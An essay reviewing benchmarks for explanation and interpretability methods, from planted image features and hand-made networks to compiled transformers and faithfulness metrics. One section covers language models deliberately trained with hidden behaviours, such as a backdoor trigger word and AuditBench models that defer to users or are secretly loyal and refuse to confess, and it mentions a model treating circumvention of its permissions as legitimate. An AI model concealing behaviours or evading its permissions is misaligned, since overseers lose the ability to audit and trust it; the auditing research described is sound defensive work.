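Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect cancer in X-rays, and most of the cancer cases come from a specialist centre that stamps the date in the corner of its images. The network may learn to look for the stamp. Developers use explanation methods partly to discover such mistakes, and *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the methods can do it. The networks in the study are now old and small, but its design is still a good example of how to make sure the right answer is known.

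They collected photographs of birds from Flickr and trained networks to tell two easily confused species apart. Before training, they replaced every label with the result of a coin toss, so nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered part of every photograph that had a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or shifting its colours, and left the others unchanged. A network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time.

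Of the 100 networks they trained this way, 70 classified more than 95% of the test photographs correctly. Such a network must rely almost entirely on the region where the alteration can appear, so a faithful explanation should place nearly all the importance there. Zhou and colleagues tested five methods that give every pixel a score. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, the shares of credit from game theory that ConceptSHAP also uses. On average, it placed 69% of the importance in a region covering 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that an even spread would have placed there.

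SHAP's success also depended on the kind of alteration. The methods were often better at pointing to a watermark than to the empty place where one would have been, although a network can base a negative verdict on the absence of a watermark. None of the methods was reliable for faint alterations, which people are least likely to notice without help.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept some of the original labels, so the birds were partly informative again. If they keep 80% of the labels and flip the rest, the birds alone allow at most 80% accuracy, the mark alone allows 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The mark adds 50 points of accuracy if counted first and 20 if counted after the birds, an average of 35. The birds add 30 points if counted first and none if counted after the mark, an average of 15. The mark should therefore get at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit,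 and more if the network makes little use of the birds. As the birds became more informative, SHAP gave less credit to watermarks, as it should, but it showed no such trend for the other alterations.

They also planted a rule in text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A small network with an attention layer learned the rule and classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than expected by chance. A developer would have learned almost nothing about this network from its attention weights, even though the rule was very simple.

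### Did the model learn the planted rule?

All of this assumes that the network learned the planted rule and no other. If the watermark and the birds both predict the label perfectly, a network can be perfectly accurate without using the watermark. An explanation that correctly ignores the watermark will then get a bad score.

Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in earlier benchmarks. In one dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the label. Its builders had shown that a network could classify the images from the background alone, and took this as proof that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was also highly accurate when shown only the animal. Nobody could tell from its accuracy whether it used the animal or the background on a complete image.

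The coin tosses remove this ambiguity. With 100 test photographs of each species, a network that ignored the alteration would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of classifying 190 of the 200 correctly. High accuracy is therefore very strong evidence that the network uses the altered region, but it does not show how. A network might recognise a watermark from two of its letters, or detect a brightened patch by comparing it with the pixels just outside. In the second case, a faithful explanation would assign some importance to pixels outside the region and lose points for it.

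Builders who want to keep meaningful labels can make the rest of the image uninformative instead. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) places six kinds of shape, such as filled circles and empty triangles, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every kind of shape appears on the same mix of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds that the networks never saw in training. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they could hardly have relied on the scenes.

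The reference marks every pixel of the shape as equally important, but the accuracy doesn't show that the network uses them all equally. A network might distinguish filled squares from filled circles by the squares' corners. An explanation that highlights only the corners would then be faithful, but if they make up a tenth of the square, its cosine similarity to the reference would be √0.1, or about 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The dataset is better suited to testing scores that need no reference, which is mainly how Domeniconi and colleagues used it. Average Drop, a popular score that resembles sufficiency and likewise rewards an explanation for highlighting everything, had the weakest correlation with the known answer.

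Balancing the backgrounds does not ensure that a less accurate network ignores them. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of small tests for explanation methods, also placed shapes on balanced backgrounds. Three explanation methods assigned about 95% of the importance to the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer classified only 82% of the test images correctly, so the background may have influenced its predictions. The lower scores could mean that the explanations were wrong, or that they correctly showed the background's influence.

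### Measuring parts instead of assuming a rule

The assumption is unnecessary if the builders can remove parts of the input cleanly and measure the effect. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) drew 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To find out how much the beak matters to a network, they render the same bird in the same scene without a beak and measure the drop in the network's score for its species. They also include birds with missing parts in the training images, so that a bird without a beak is familiar to the network. This solves the main problem with deletion and, unlike ROAR, doesn't require training a second network.

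A species can often be identified from a few of its parts, so different networks may rely on different ones. This isn't a problem for the reference, because it comes from the network's own responses. However, Hesse and colleagues assume that the effects of single parts are a fair summary of the network. If a beak and wings each suffice to identify a species, the reference may give no importance to either, as with redundant words in a review.

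They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Most of the methods could identify which areas mattered, but all of them were weak at estimating how much each area mattered relative to the others.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design in September 2026. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, then turned each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the bird's centre to successive points on its edge. Removing a wing from the drawing changes a known stretch of the series. The time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, on a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy and has a maximum of 1. That low score doesn't invalidate a measured reference, though it would invalidate a test that assumed the classifier had learned the species correctly.

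They also built a test for tables with three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The reference importance of a feature is the change in the network's output when that feature falls by one step. Gradient, a method that reports the slope of the output with respect to each feature, scored 0.98 out of 1 for overlap with the reference. The next best method scored 0.78, and the popular LIME scored 0.56.

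Gradient's score is less impressive than it looks, because the change over one small step is almost exactly the slope multiplied by the size of the step. The benchmark and the method calculate nearly the same thing. The labels in this test come from a weighted sum of sine curves:

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

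When x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.5, x₁ contributes 0.5 to the sum and x₃ contributes 0.09. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering x₃ by one step reduces it by 0.0014. For a network that followed this formula, the reference would rate x₃ more than 20 times as important as x₁. That rating correctly shows which small change would matter most. But a method that explains why the sum is as high as it is would rank x₁ first, and it would lose points for doing so.

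### Models made by hand

A network trained on planted data may still learn something unintended. Setting the weights by hand avoids this risk because the network is never trained. Lee and colleagues therefore pair most of their tables of artificial data with handmade networks, each with one simple kind of behaviour. They compare them to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on single parts of a program.

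One test is about features that cancel each other. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but it means little if the patient has just taken a drug against fever. A minimal network with this kind of behaviour is

$$y = \max(0,\ 2x - 100c)$$

where x is a measurement between 0 and 10, and c is 1 if something cancels it and 0 if nothing does. Suppose x = 3 and c = 1. The output is max(0, 6 − 100), which is 0. Without the cancelling feature it would have been 6.

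The benchmark calculates the reference by setting features to zero one after the other. Setting c to zero raises the output from 0 to 6, so c gets −6. Setting x to zero as well lowers the output from 6 to 0, so x gets 6. The table compares these values with those that two kinds of explanation method would give.

| | Importance of x | Importance of c |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | −6 |
| Gradient-based methods | 0 | 0 |
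| Exact Shapley values | 3 | −3 |

Gradient-based methods use the slope of the output, which is zero here because small changes to x or c leave the output at 0. A user would conclude that neither feature played any part. Shapley values have the right signs but are half the correct size.

Lee and colleagues ran seven methods on networks with ten or more features. These are the mean squared errors of six of them on the hand-made networks, where lower is better:

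| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling | Switching | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |

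The first three are gradient-based. All six are perfect when the network simply adds up weighted features, but none is perfect on every test. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate the same Shapley values, so KernelSHAP's much larger errors probably come from rough estimates rather than a bad definition of importance.

In the switching test, one feature determines the weight of another, as when a client's age determines how much salary counts towards a credit score. Suppose the output is 2x when c = 0 and 5x when c = 1. With x = 3 and c = 1 again, the output is 15. Here the benchmark sets x to zero first, which lowers the output to 0. Setting c to zero afterwards changes nothing, so the reference gives x all 15 points and c none. The exact Shapley values would be 10.5 for x and 4.5 for c.

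The order of removal therefore strongly affects the reference, and Lee and colleagues use opposite orders in the two tests. If they had removed x first in the cancelling test, the reference would have been zero for both features, and the gradient-based methods would have been exactly right. If they had removed c first in the switching test, the reference would have been 6 for x and 9 for c. Shapley values average over the two orders, so even a perfect estimate of them has an error in both tests. The chosen orders are defensible, especially in the cancelling test, where an explanation that omitted the drug would hardly help a doctor. But even complete knowledge of a network doesn't determine how to divide credit between features that act together, and some of the differences in the table reflect the builders' choice of order.

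Hand-made networks are more clearly useful for finding mistakes in software. In one test, some features have no effect on the probabilities, so every method should give them zero importance. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular library of explanation methods, which did not apply a normalisation step where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended. With the step in the right place, the error was zero. On an ordinary network, a developer could not have known that the scores were wrong.

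### Programs turned into transformers

The networks in *XAI-Units* are tiny, and the benchmark still tests only explanations of how inputs influence the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know which parts of a network do what, and in which order, to compute its output. To test their methods, they need networks whose internal workings are known.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a short written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One of their programs calculates the share of letters so far that are "x". It has two steps:

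- mark each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't
- at each position, average the marks up to that point

For the input "xacx" the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1, and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler turns each step into a standard transformer component. An operation on single letters, like the marking, becomes a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. An operation that combines positions, like the averaging, becomes an attention head, which moves information between positions. The compiler then puts the components in order and gives every variable its own place in the network's working memory. Here the memory has 14 dimensions, of which twelve encode the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages.

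A method that claims to find mechanisms should report that an early layer marks each "x" and that a later attention head averages the marks. This is a different kind of reference from a concept effect. Another network could mark every letter that isn't an "x", average those marks and subtract the result from 1. The two networks would give the same output for every input, so any benchmark that only changes inputs would have the same reference for both. But a correct description of one network's mechanism would be wrong for the other.

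Transformers compiled with Tracr keep every variable separate, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into few dimensions, so the features overlap. Lindner and colleagues say the compiled models are not necessarily realistic, though a network could in principle learn such weights. They also experimented with compressing the models' memory, which forces variables to share dimensions.

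*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise. Its 86 small transformers learn their weights by training, as ordinary networks do, but the training forces them to carry out the task through a known circuit, a particular set of components and connections. Most of the circuits come from Tracr. The training procedure copies an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and penalises the network if its output doesn't change as the written program's would. It also penalises any influence from components outside the circuit. Without this second penalty, the networks did not implement the circuits correctly.

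The benchmark compares methods that search a network for its circuit. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time, was substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients. Researchers could not have established this on an ordinary language model, because nobody knows its true circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) returns to the open question of whether such methods recover real mechanisms.

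Each *InterpBench* model contains only one circuit for one simple task. A language model contains a great many, and they may share components.

### Language models with something to hide

Researchers can't compile a chatbot by hand, but they can train an existing one to do something new. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to reply with a Chinese character whenever "Bumfuzzle" appears in a prompt. A faithful explanation of that reply should identify "Bumfuzzle" as the trigger.

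They made two versions. One kept the original model's general abilities. The other was trained more aggressively and lost most of its arithmetic skill, with accuracy on school maths problems falling from about 50% to 8%. Both gave the planted reply every time in the published check. The scores below are higher when a method gives a larger share of importance to the trigger word.

| Method | Version with abilities intact | Version with aggressive training |
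|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Feature ablation, which removes one word at a time and measures the change, gets a perfect score on one version and almost zero on the other, even though both follow the planted rule. The methods rank in the same order on both versions, but their scores depend heavily on how the builders planted the rule, and they are lower on the version that more closely resembles a normal language model.

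A trigger word is also easy to define. Researchers who worry about dishonest or disloyal models instead use auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. The reference is the first group's own description of what it trained the model to do. It describes a general tendency of the model rather than the cause of one output, so investigators have to find the situations in which the behaviour appears as well as recognise it.

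For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, covering 14 behaviours between them. Some models defer to the user's opinions, some oppose the regulation of AI and some are secretly loyal to a particular country. All of them are trained not to confess when asked directly. The investigator is an autonomous AI agent with a set of tools, which the researchers can change to see which ones help.

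The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. How the model learned the behaviour also mattered a lot. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still. A single success rate for an auditing tool would therefore mean little without a description of how the builders trained the models.

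Auditing games also rely on the assumption behind planted data, that the model learns exactly what its training was meant to teach. But training can fail to instil the intended behaviour in some situations, or add a behaviour that nobody intended. An investigator who correctly reports the extra behaviour would be scored as wrong because the reference doesn't include it.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

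Critics of planted answers argue that an artificial rule may be easier to find than a learned one, or that the network may represent it differently. There is good evidence for both concerns. The trigger-word scores changed more than tenfold between two models with the same rule, and the difficulty of an audit depended on the training technique. The tools that had earlier helped to uncover planted behaviours failed to improve predictions in CHIVE. Predicting causes is a different task from uncovering a behaviour, but the tools' success with planted behaviours did not guarantee that they would help with prediction.

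The usual reply is that these tests can rule methods out. *InterpBench* describes itself as a worst-case analysis, in the sense that methods that can't recover accurate circuits in its small models will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. Zhou and colleagues similarly advise developers to try their explanation methods on a model that is certain to use a known feature before applying them to the model they care about.

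This reply works only if the artificial case is at least as easy as the real one, and it isn't always. In the cancelling test, Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-made networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so the slope is less likely to vanish. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained networks only approximated the planted rule and the reference may not have fitted them perfectly. Even so, the hand-made version seems to have exaggerated the weakness of gradient-based methods.

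A method that fails on an artificial model therefore doesn't necessarily fail on a real one. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people have no reason to believe an explanation method if its answers are wrong wherever someone can check them. Attention weights may work better on ordinary reviews than they did on the beer reviews with planted articles, but anyone who claims this needs to provide evidence.

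## Do different references rank explanation methods alike?

CEBaB and LIBERTy rank model-written counterfactuals and matching methods in opposite orders. CEBaB uses restaurant reviews edited by people, while LIBERTy uses texts that GPT-4o wrote from a known causal model. On CEBaB, counterfactuals written by ChatGPT did better, with an error distance of about 0.3, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method. On LIBERTy, fine-tuned matching did better, with an error distance of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. One of the references may be faulty, or both may be sound and measure different things.

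### How large the reversal is

LIBERTy's averages hide big differences between its three datasets. These are the error distances for each, averaged over the five explained models, where lower is better:

| Method | Nurse interviews | Forum posts | Personal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Pre-trained matching | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Sentence matching | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
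| Approx (matching on concept values) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| ConVecs (matching on concept probabilities) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Gemini's edits did much worse than matching only on the forum posts, and on the nurse interviews they beat two of the five matching methods. Without the forum posts, Gemini's average error distance would be 0.495, and sentence matching and pre-trained matching would both average 0.505. Those two methods use no information about the task except which texts have the new concept value. They still beat Gemini in order-faithfulness on every dataset, so the reversal remains. But by error distance, matching clearly beats Gemini on LIBERTy only when it has learned something about the labels or the concepts.

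### Whether people and language models edit alike

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to CEBaB's human editors, who make small edits that a language model can imitate closely, especially when the text is short and simple. On LIBERTy, resembling a human edit does not raise a method's score.

Some of the CEBaB results fit this account. The small T5 model trained on human edits did slightly better than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT is a much stronger writer. However, all three LIBERTy datasets have the same kind of reference, so the account can't explain why Gemini's error was 0.20 higher on forum posts than on nurse interviews. The experiments on the two benchmarks also differed in the language models that wrote the edits, the models being explained and the kinds of text, and any of these could have contributed.

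A direct test would compare both references on the same texts. People could edit a few hundred of LIBERTy's originals under CEBaB's instructions, and researchers could then score Gemini's edits and the matching methods against both sets of answers. At the 65 cents per revision that Kaushik and colleagues paid for film reviews, 300 edits would cost about $200, not including the cost of checking them.

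### Whether moving mediators explain it

CEBaB's editors were told to change one concept and leave the others alone, whereas LIBERTy's program also recalculates every concept that depends on the changed one. Under LIBERTy's equations, about half of all changes to a nurse's gender also change the nurse's department. An edit that changes only the gender leaves out this change of department, which LIBERTy's reference includes.

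The references do differ in this way, but that doesn't explain why matching won. Approx looks for texts that share all, or all but one, of the other concepts, so it generally misses the change of department too. Its average error was still only 0.45, compared with 0.55 for Gemini's edits.

The comparison of prompts in LIBERTy's preprint also counts against this explanation. If the problem were that Gemini held the mediators fixed, a prompt that lets them vary should help. These are the averages for the four prompts on the personal statements:

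| Prompt | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fix All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Only Change | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Toker and colleagues chose the Mediators and Confounders prompt for all their other experiments, but it ranks third on both measures. Fix All ranks first. They describe it as an instruction to hold all the other concepts fixed, although its wording is looser. Either way, naming the mediators and allowing them to change brought no advantage over Fix All.

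Gemini probably couldn't tell how the mediators should change. The equations are invented, and an applicant's personal statement contains no information about what education or experience the applicant would have had under them at a different age. Toker and colleagues point out that the language models were never exposed to the process that generated the data. A wrong guess about a mediator can add more error than leaving it unchanged. The choice of prompt has little effect on the reversal, because 0.03 is small compared with the 0.21 gap between Gemini's edits and fine-tuned matching. The comparison covers only one dataset and the three small explained models trained on it.

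The nurse data would allow a sharper test of whether mediators explain the reversal. Only the outcome depends on a nurse's department or seniority, so changing either one leaves the other concepts in the interview unchanged. These two concepts account for 24 of the 56 possible changes. If Gemini's edits do worse than matching by as much on those 24 as on the rest, mediators have little to do with the reversal. Toker and colleagues average their main results over all the changes, so those results don't show how the two groups compare.

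### Length, and where the matches come from

The texts in LIBERTy's three datasets average between 311 and 351 words, far more than CEBaB's short reviews. Length could matter because a long text may express a concept in many places, and an editor has to find them all. Kaushik and colleagues had two people edit the same film reviews, and the two agreed less about where to edit when the reviews were longer. Within LIBERTy, however, Gemini had its lowest error on the nurse interviews, which are the longest texts. The three averages are too close together for this result to rule out an effect of length. Researchers could test for one by generating shorter texts from the same equations and checking whether Gemini's edits improve.

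The source of the matches is harder to rule out as a factor. On LIBERTy, GPT-4o wrote both the reference and all the texts a matching method can choose from, using the same equations and kinds of template. Gemini's edits are the only texts in the comparison from another language model. The matches therefore share small patterns in GPT-4o's writing with the reference, while the edits may not. This could favor matching if the explained model reacts to those patterns.

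Toker and colleagues deliberately used a different language model for the edits, which avoids the circularity in the tweet benchmark by Gat and colleagues. The matching methods, however, draw their candidates from the same distribution as the reference. Toker and colleagues see this as an advantage of matching, but someone explaining a model of real interviews can't expect matches that resemble the counterfactual so closely. On CEBaB, matching was instead at a disadvantage, because it searched among diners' own reviews while paid editors had written the reference.

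Still, a common source can't explain most of fine-tuned matching's lead, because all five matching methods chose among texts by GPT-4o, yet their errors ranged from 0.34 to 0.51. Having GPT-4o write the edits too would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of writer.

None of the four explanations for the reversal is established, and length and mediators have the weakest support. The reversal also doesn't show that either reference is faulty. CEBaB's pairs measure how a classifier responds when someone edits one aspect of a text, while LIBERTy's measure how it responds when GPT-4o rewrites the whole text for a person whose circumstances differ in one respect and its consequences. A language model that edits well directly imitates CEBaB's intervention, so it should do well there, but that success is weak evidence that it can estimate the effect LIBERTy measures.

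Both benchmarks rank simple matching on concepts highly. On CEBaB it performed best among the methods that Abraham and colleagues compared, and on LIBERTy the two methods of this kind, ConVecs and Approx, came second and third. Toker and colleagues also report that the matching methods followed similar trends on both benchmarks. ConceptSHAP came last in the original CEBaB comparison and did worse than guessing on LIBERTy. Developers who have labels for the relevant concepts therefore have some reason to start with matching, whichever effect they want to estimate.

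### Planted and natural behaviour

Results also conflict for the three activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Each had helped investigators in earlier auditing games with planted behaviours, but none improved predictions about natural behaviours in CHIVE.

The tests differ in where the behaviour comes from and in what they measure. In an auditing game, a tool that describes a topic the model is concealing gives investigators a lead. In CHIVE, the predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge whether an edit would change it, and the tools usually described things that were already visible in the transcript.

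In one successful case, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor correctly attribute Gemma's error about the randomNum function to misleading parameter names. The predictor still had to infer that cause, because the description only restated Gemma's misreading of the function. Failures in other cases offset successes like this one.

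A planted behaviour may also be easier to read from activations than a natural mistake. Developers train it in deliberately, often with many examples of the same thing, while a natural mistake may result from several weak influences. The tests with a planted trigger word showed how much the training can matter, but they used a different kind of explanation method, so they only make this plausible for activation tools.

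Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking CHIVE's question about models with planted behaviours. For example, a model might have been made to defer to users who state an opinion. A predictor, with or without the tools, would read one of the model's conversations and judge whether deleting the user's opinion would change the answer. If the tools improved the predictor's judgements, the origin of the behaviour would matter. If they didn't, the more likely explanation would be that the tools are good at revealing hidden behaviours but poor at identifying what causes visible ones.

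Karvonen and colleagues discuss a related difference between CHIVE and Anthropic's published safety reports. Those reports often make claims about what a model believed, for example that it saw getting around its permissions as a legitimate strategy. A tool might detect such a belief even if it can't predict the effect of an edit. Investigators can also focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, whereas CHIVE averages over ordinary cases. They often take readings after the model has acted, when a representation of past deception could be quite different from an intention to deceive.

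But a claim about a belief often implies a causal claim. The model's belief that the strategy was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it not believed this. CHIVE tests this kind of causal claim. Most of the reports' case studies also don't compare their results with those of an investigator who reads only the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the tools added.

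In another experiment, training on natural behaviours did help models predict the effect of a planted cue. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to predict whether edits would change their own behaviour, using CHIVE's measured outcomes. They then tested the models on questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer B. The models had to predict whether removing the hint would change their answer. Both improved substantially over their untrained versions, although the training data contained no hints. This experiment tested training rather than activation tools, but it kept the question the same while changing the cause from natural to planted. That makes the change in question a somewhat more likely reason for the tools' failure than the change in the cause's origin.

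CHIVE's labels come from measured changes in behaviour, and the builders of an auditing game know what they tried to train, so the conflict does not point to a faulty reference either. A method can find a planted behaviour and still fail to predict the causes of natural ones. The two results are compatible as long as nobody treats the success as evidence for causal claims.

### Testing the metrics themselves

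Even with a sound reference, a benchmark can rank explanations wrongly if its metric can't distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) test for this with a framework called Causal Diagnosticity, in which they plant a fact in a language model.

In one example, the researchers edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy to treat London as the capital. When asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" should be faithful to the Berlin copy, and the same sentence with London should be unfaithful to it. A metric passes if it scores the Berlin explanation higher than the London one on the Berlin copy.

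Diagnosticity is the share of pairs on which the metric passes:

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar{\varepsilon}_i,\,\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\in Z} \mathbb{1}\big(\mathcal{F}_{\bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) > \mathcal{F}_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\big)$$

Z is the set of pairs, ε̄ is the explanation that fits the edited model M̄, and ε̃ is the one that fits the other copy. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect metric scores 1, and Zaman and Srivastava use 0.5 as the score of a random one. Earlier researchers used the same measure for explanations that score each word, with random scores as the unfaithful explanations. For prose explanations, random text wouldn't work as the unfaithful version, because it isn't a meaningful explanation.

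The framework has four tasks. In each, the two copies should reach the same answer from different facts:

| Task | Question | Facts in one copy | Facts in the other copy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact check | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to Tonga or France? | Athens and Paris are capitals | Both are cities in those countries, but at least one isn't the capital | France |
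| Object counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? | The grape and the kiwifruit are | The countertop and the kiwifruit are | 2 |
| Multi-step reasoning | A question that needs several facts | GPT-4o changes one fact | GPT-4o changes it differently | Same for both |

In the main experiments, the researchers put the new facts in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. They also wrote the explanations themselves, because an edited model often doesn't mention the new fact when it explains its answer.

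They tested seven metrics. Two of them, counterfactual edits and simulatability, are familiar from earlier benchmarks. The counterfactual edits test inserts a random word and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Simulatability is used here in its older form, where an observer predicts the answer to the same question. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation.

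The other four metrics alter the explanation before the model answers. Early answering cuts it short, the filler tokens metric replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts errors. These three give a higher score when the change affects the answer more, on the assumption that a larger effect means the model was using the explanation. Paraphrasing rewords the explanation and gives a higher score when the answer stays the same.

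Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma 2 9B, both small models from 2024, rounded to two decimal places. CC-SHAP appears twice because it applies both to explanations written after the answer and to reasoning written before it.

| Metric | Fact check | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
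| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
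| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that every metric often fails to beat the random baseline. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring above 0.5 in all eight measurements, though significantly so in only five.

### Why two metrics scored zero

Simulatability and counterfactual edits score near zero because this formula counts a tie as a failure, and these two metrics nearly always tie. A metric that labeled each explanation faithful or unfaithful at random, with equal probability, would pass only 25% of the time, because half the pairs would tie and half the rest would go the wrong way. The baseline of 0.5 is therefore too high for yes-or-no metrics. The researchers found that finer-grained scores did better on every task. For Qwen on fact checking, filler tokens went from 0.008 as a yes-or-no metric to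 0.824 as a continuous one. They take this as evidence that continuous metrics are more diagnostic, but the absence of ties accounts for some of the gain.

The ties also follow from the design. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so an observer who reads either one will predict "no". A randomly inserted word appears in neither explanation, so the counterfactual test should score them alike. The low scores mean these two metrics can't detect the kind of difference this framework creates, but they might still detect others.

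Simulatability on changed questions, which Mayne and colleagues and CHIVE use, would probably do much better here. An observer who reads that Berlin is the capital of France will expect a "yes" to "Is Berlin the capital of France?" The Berlin copy should answer "yes" and the London copy "no". The result for the older form of simulatability is not evidence against the newer one.

### Whether the edits changed the reasoning

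Causal Diagnosticity assumes that each edit changed the model's reasoning as intended. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. If the edit worked, the explanation that fits it should have lower perplexity under the edited model than the other explanation in the pair. This was true of nearly all the pairs in the fact-checking task and of fewer in object counting and multi-step reasoning. In the analogy task it was true of less than half, probably because the models had strong prior knowledge of well-known capitals.

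The reference for the analogy task is therefore faulty, at least in the main experiments. If an edit fails and the model still relies on the real capitals, the supposedly unfaithful explanation may be the accurate one, and a perfect metric would lose a point for scoring it higher. We therefore can't tell whether CC-SHAP works from its analogy scores, which are around 0.9 for Gemma and 0.3 for Qwen.

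The check is also weak when the edits seem to have succeeded. The new fact is in the prompt, so an explanation that repeats its wording will have lower perplexity whether or not the model used the fact to answer. The researchers acknowledge that perplexity is only an indication of success, and that their framework assumes that edits carry over to different phrasings and to further reasoning.

They also repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, a method that changes the model's weights. Fact-checking edits succeeded much less often with MEMIT, while edits for analogies and counting succeeded more often. The researchers report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the two methods' diagnosticity scores and conclude that the choice of editing method doesn't significantly alter the results.

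Those correlations depend heavily on two metrics, simulatability and counterfactual edits, which scored close to zero with both editing methods. Without them, the correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.89 for analogies, 0.15 for object counting and −0.37 for fact checking. These figures are rough because only six scores remain for each task, but they give little support to the claim that the editing method hardly matters. On fact checking, filler tokens had the highest score, 0.824, when the new facts were in the prompt, but scored 0.459 with MEMIT.

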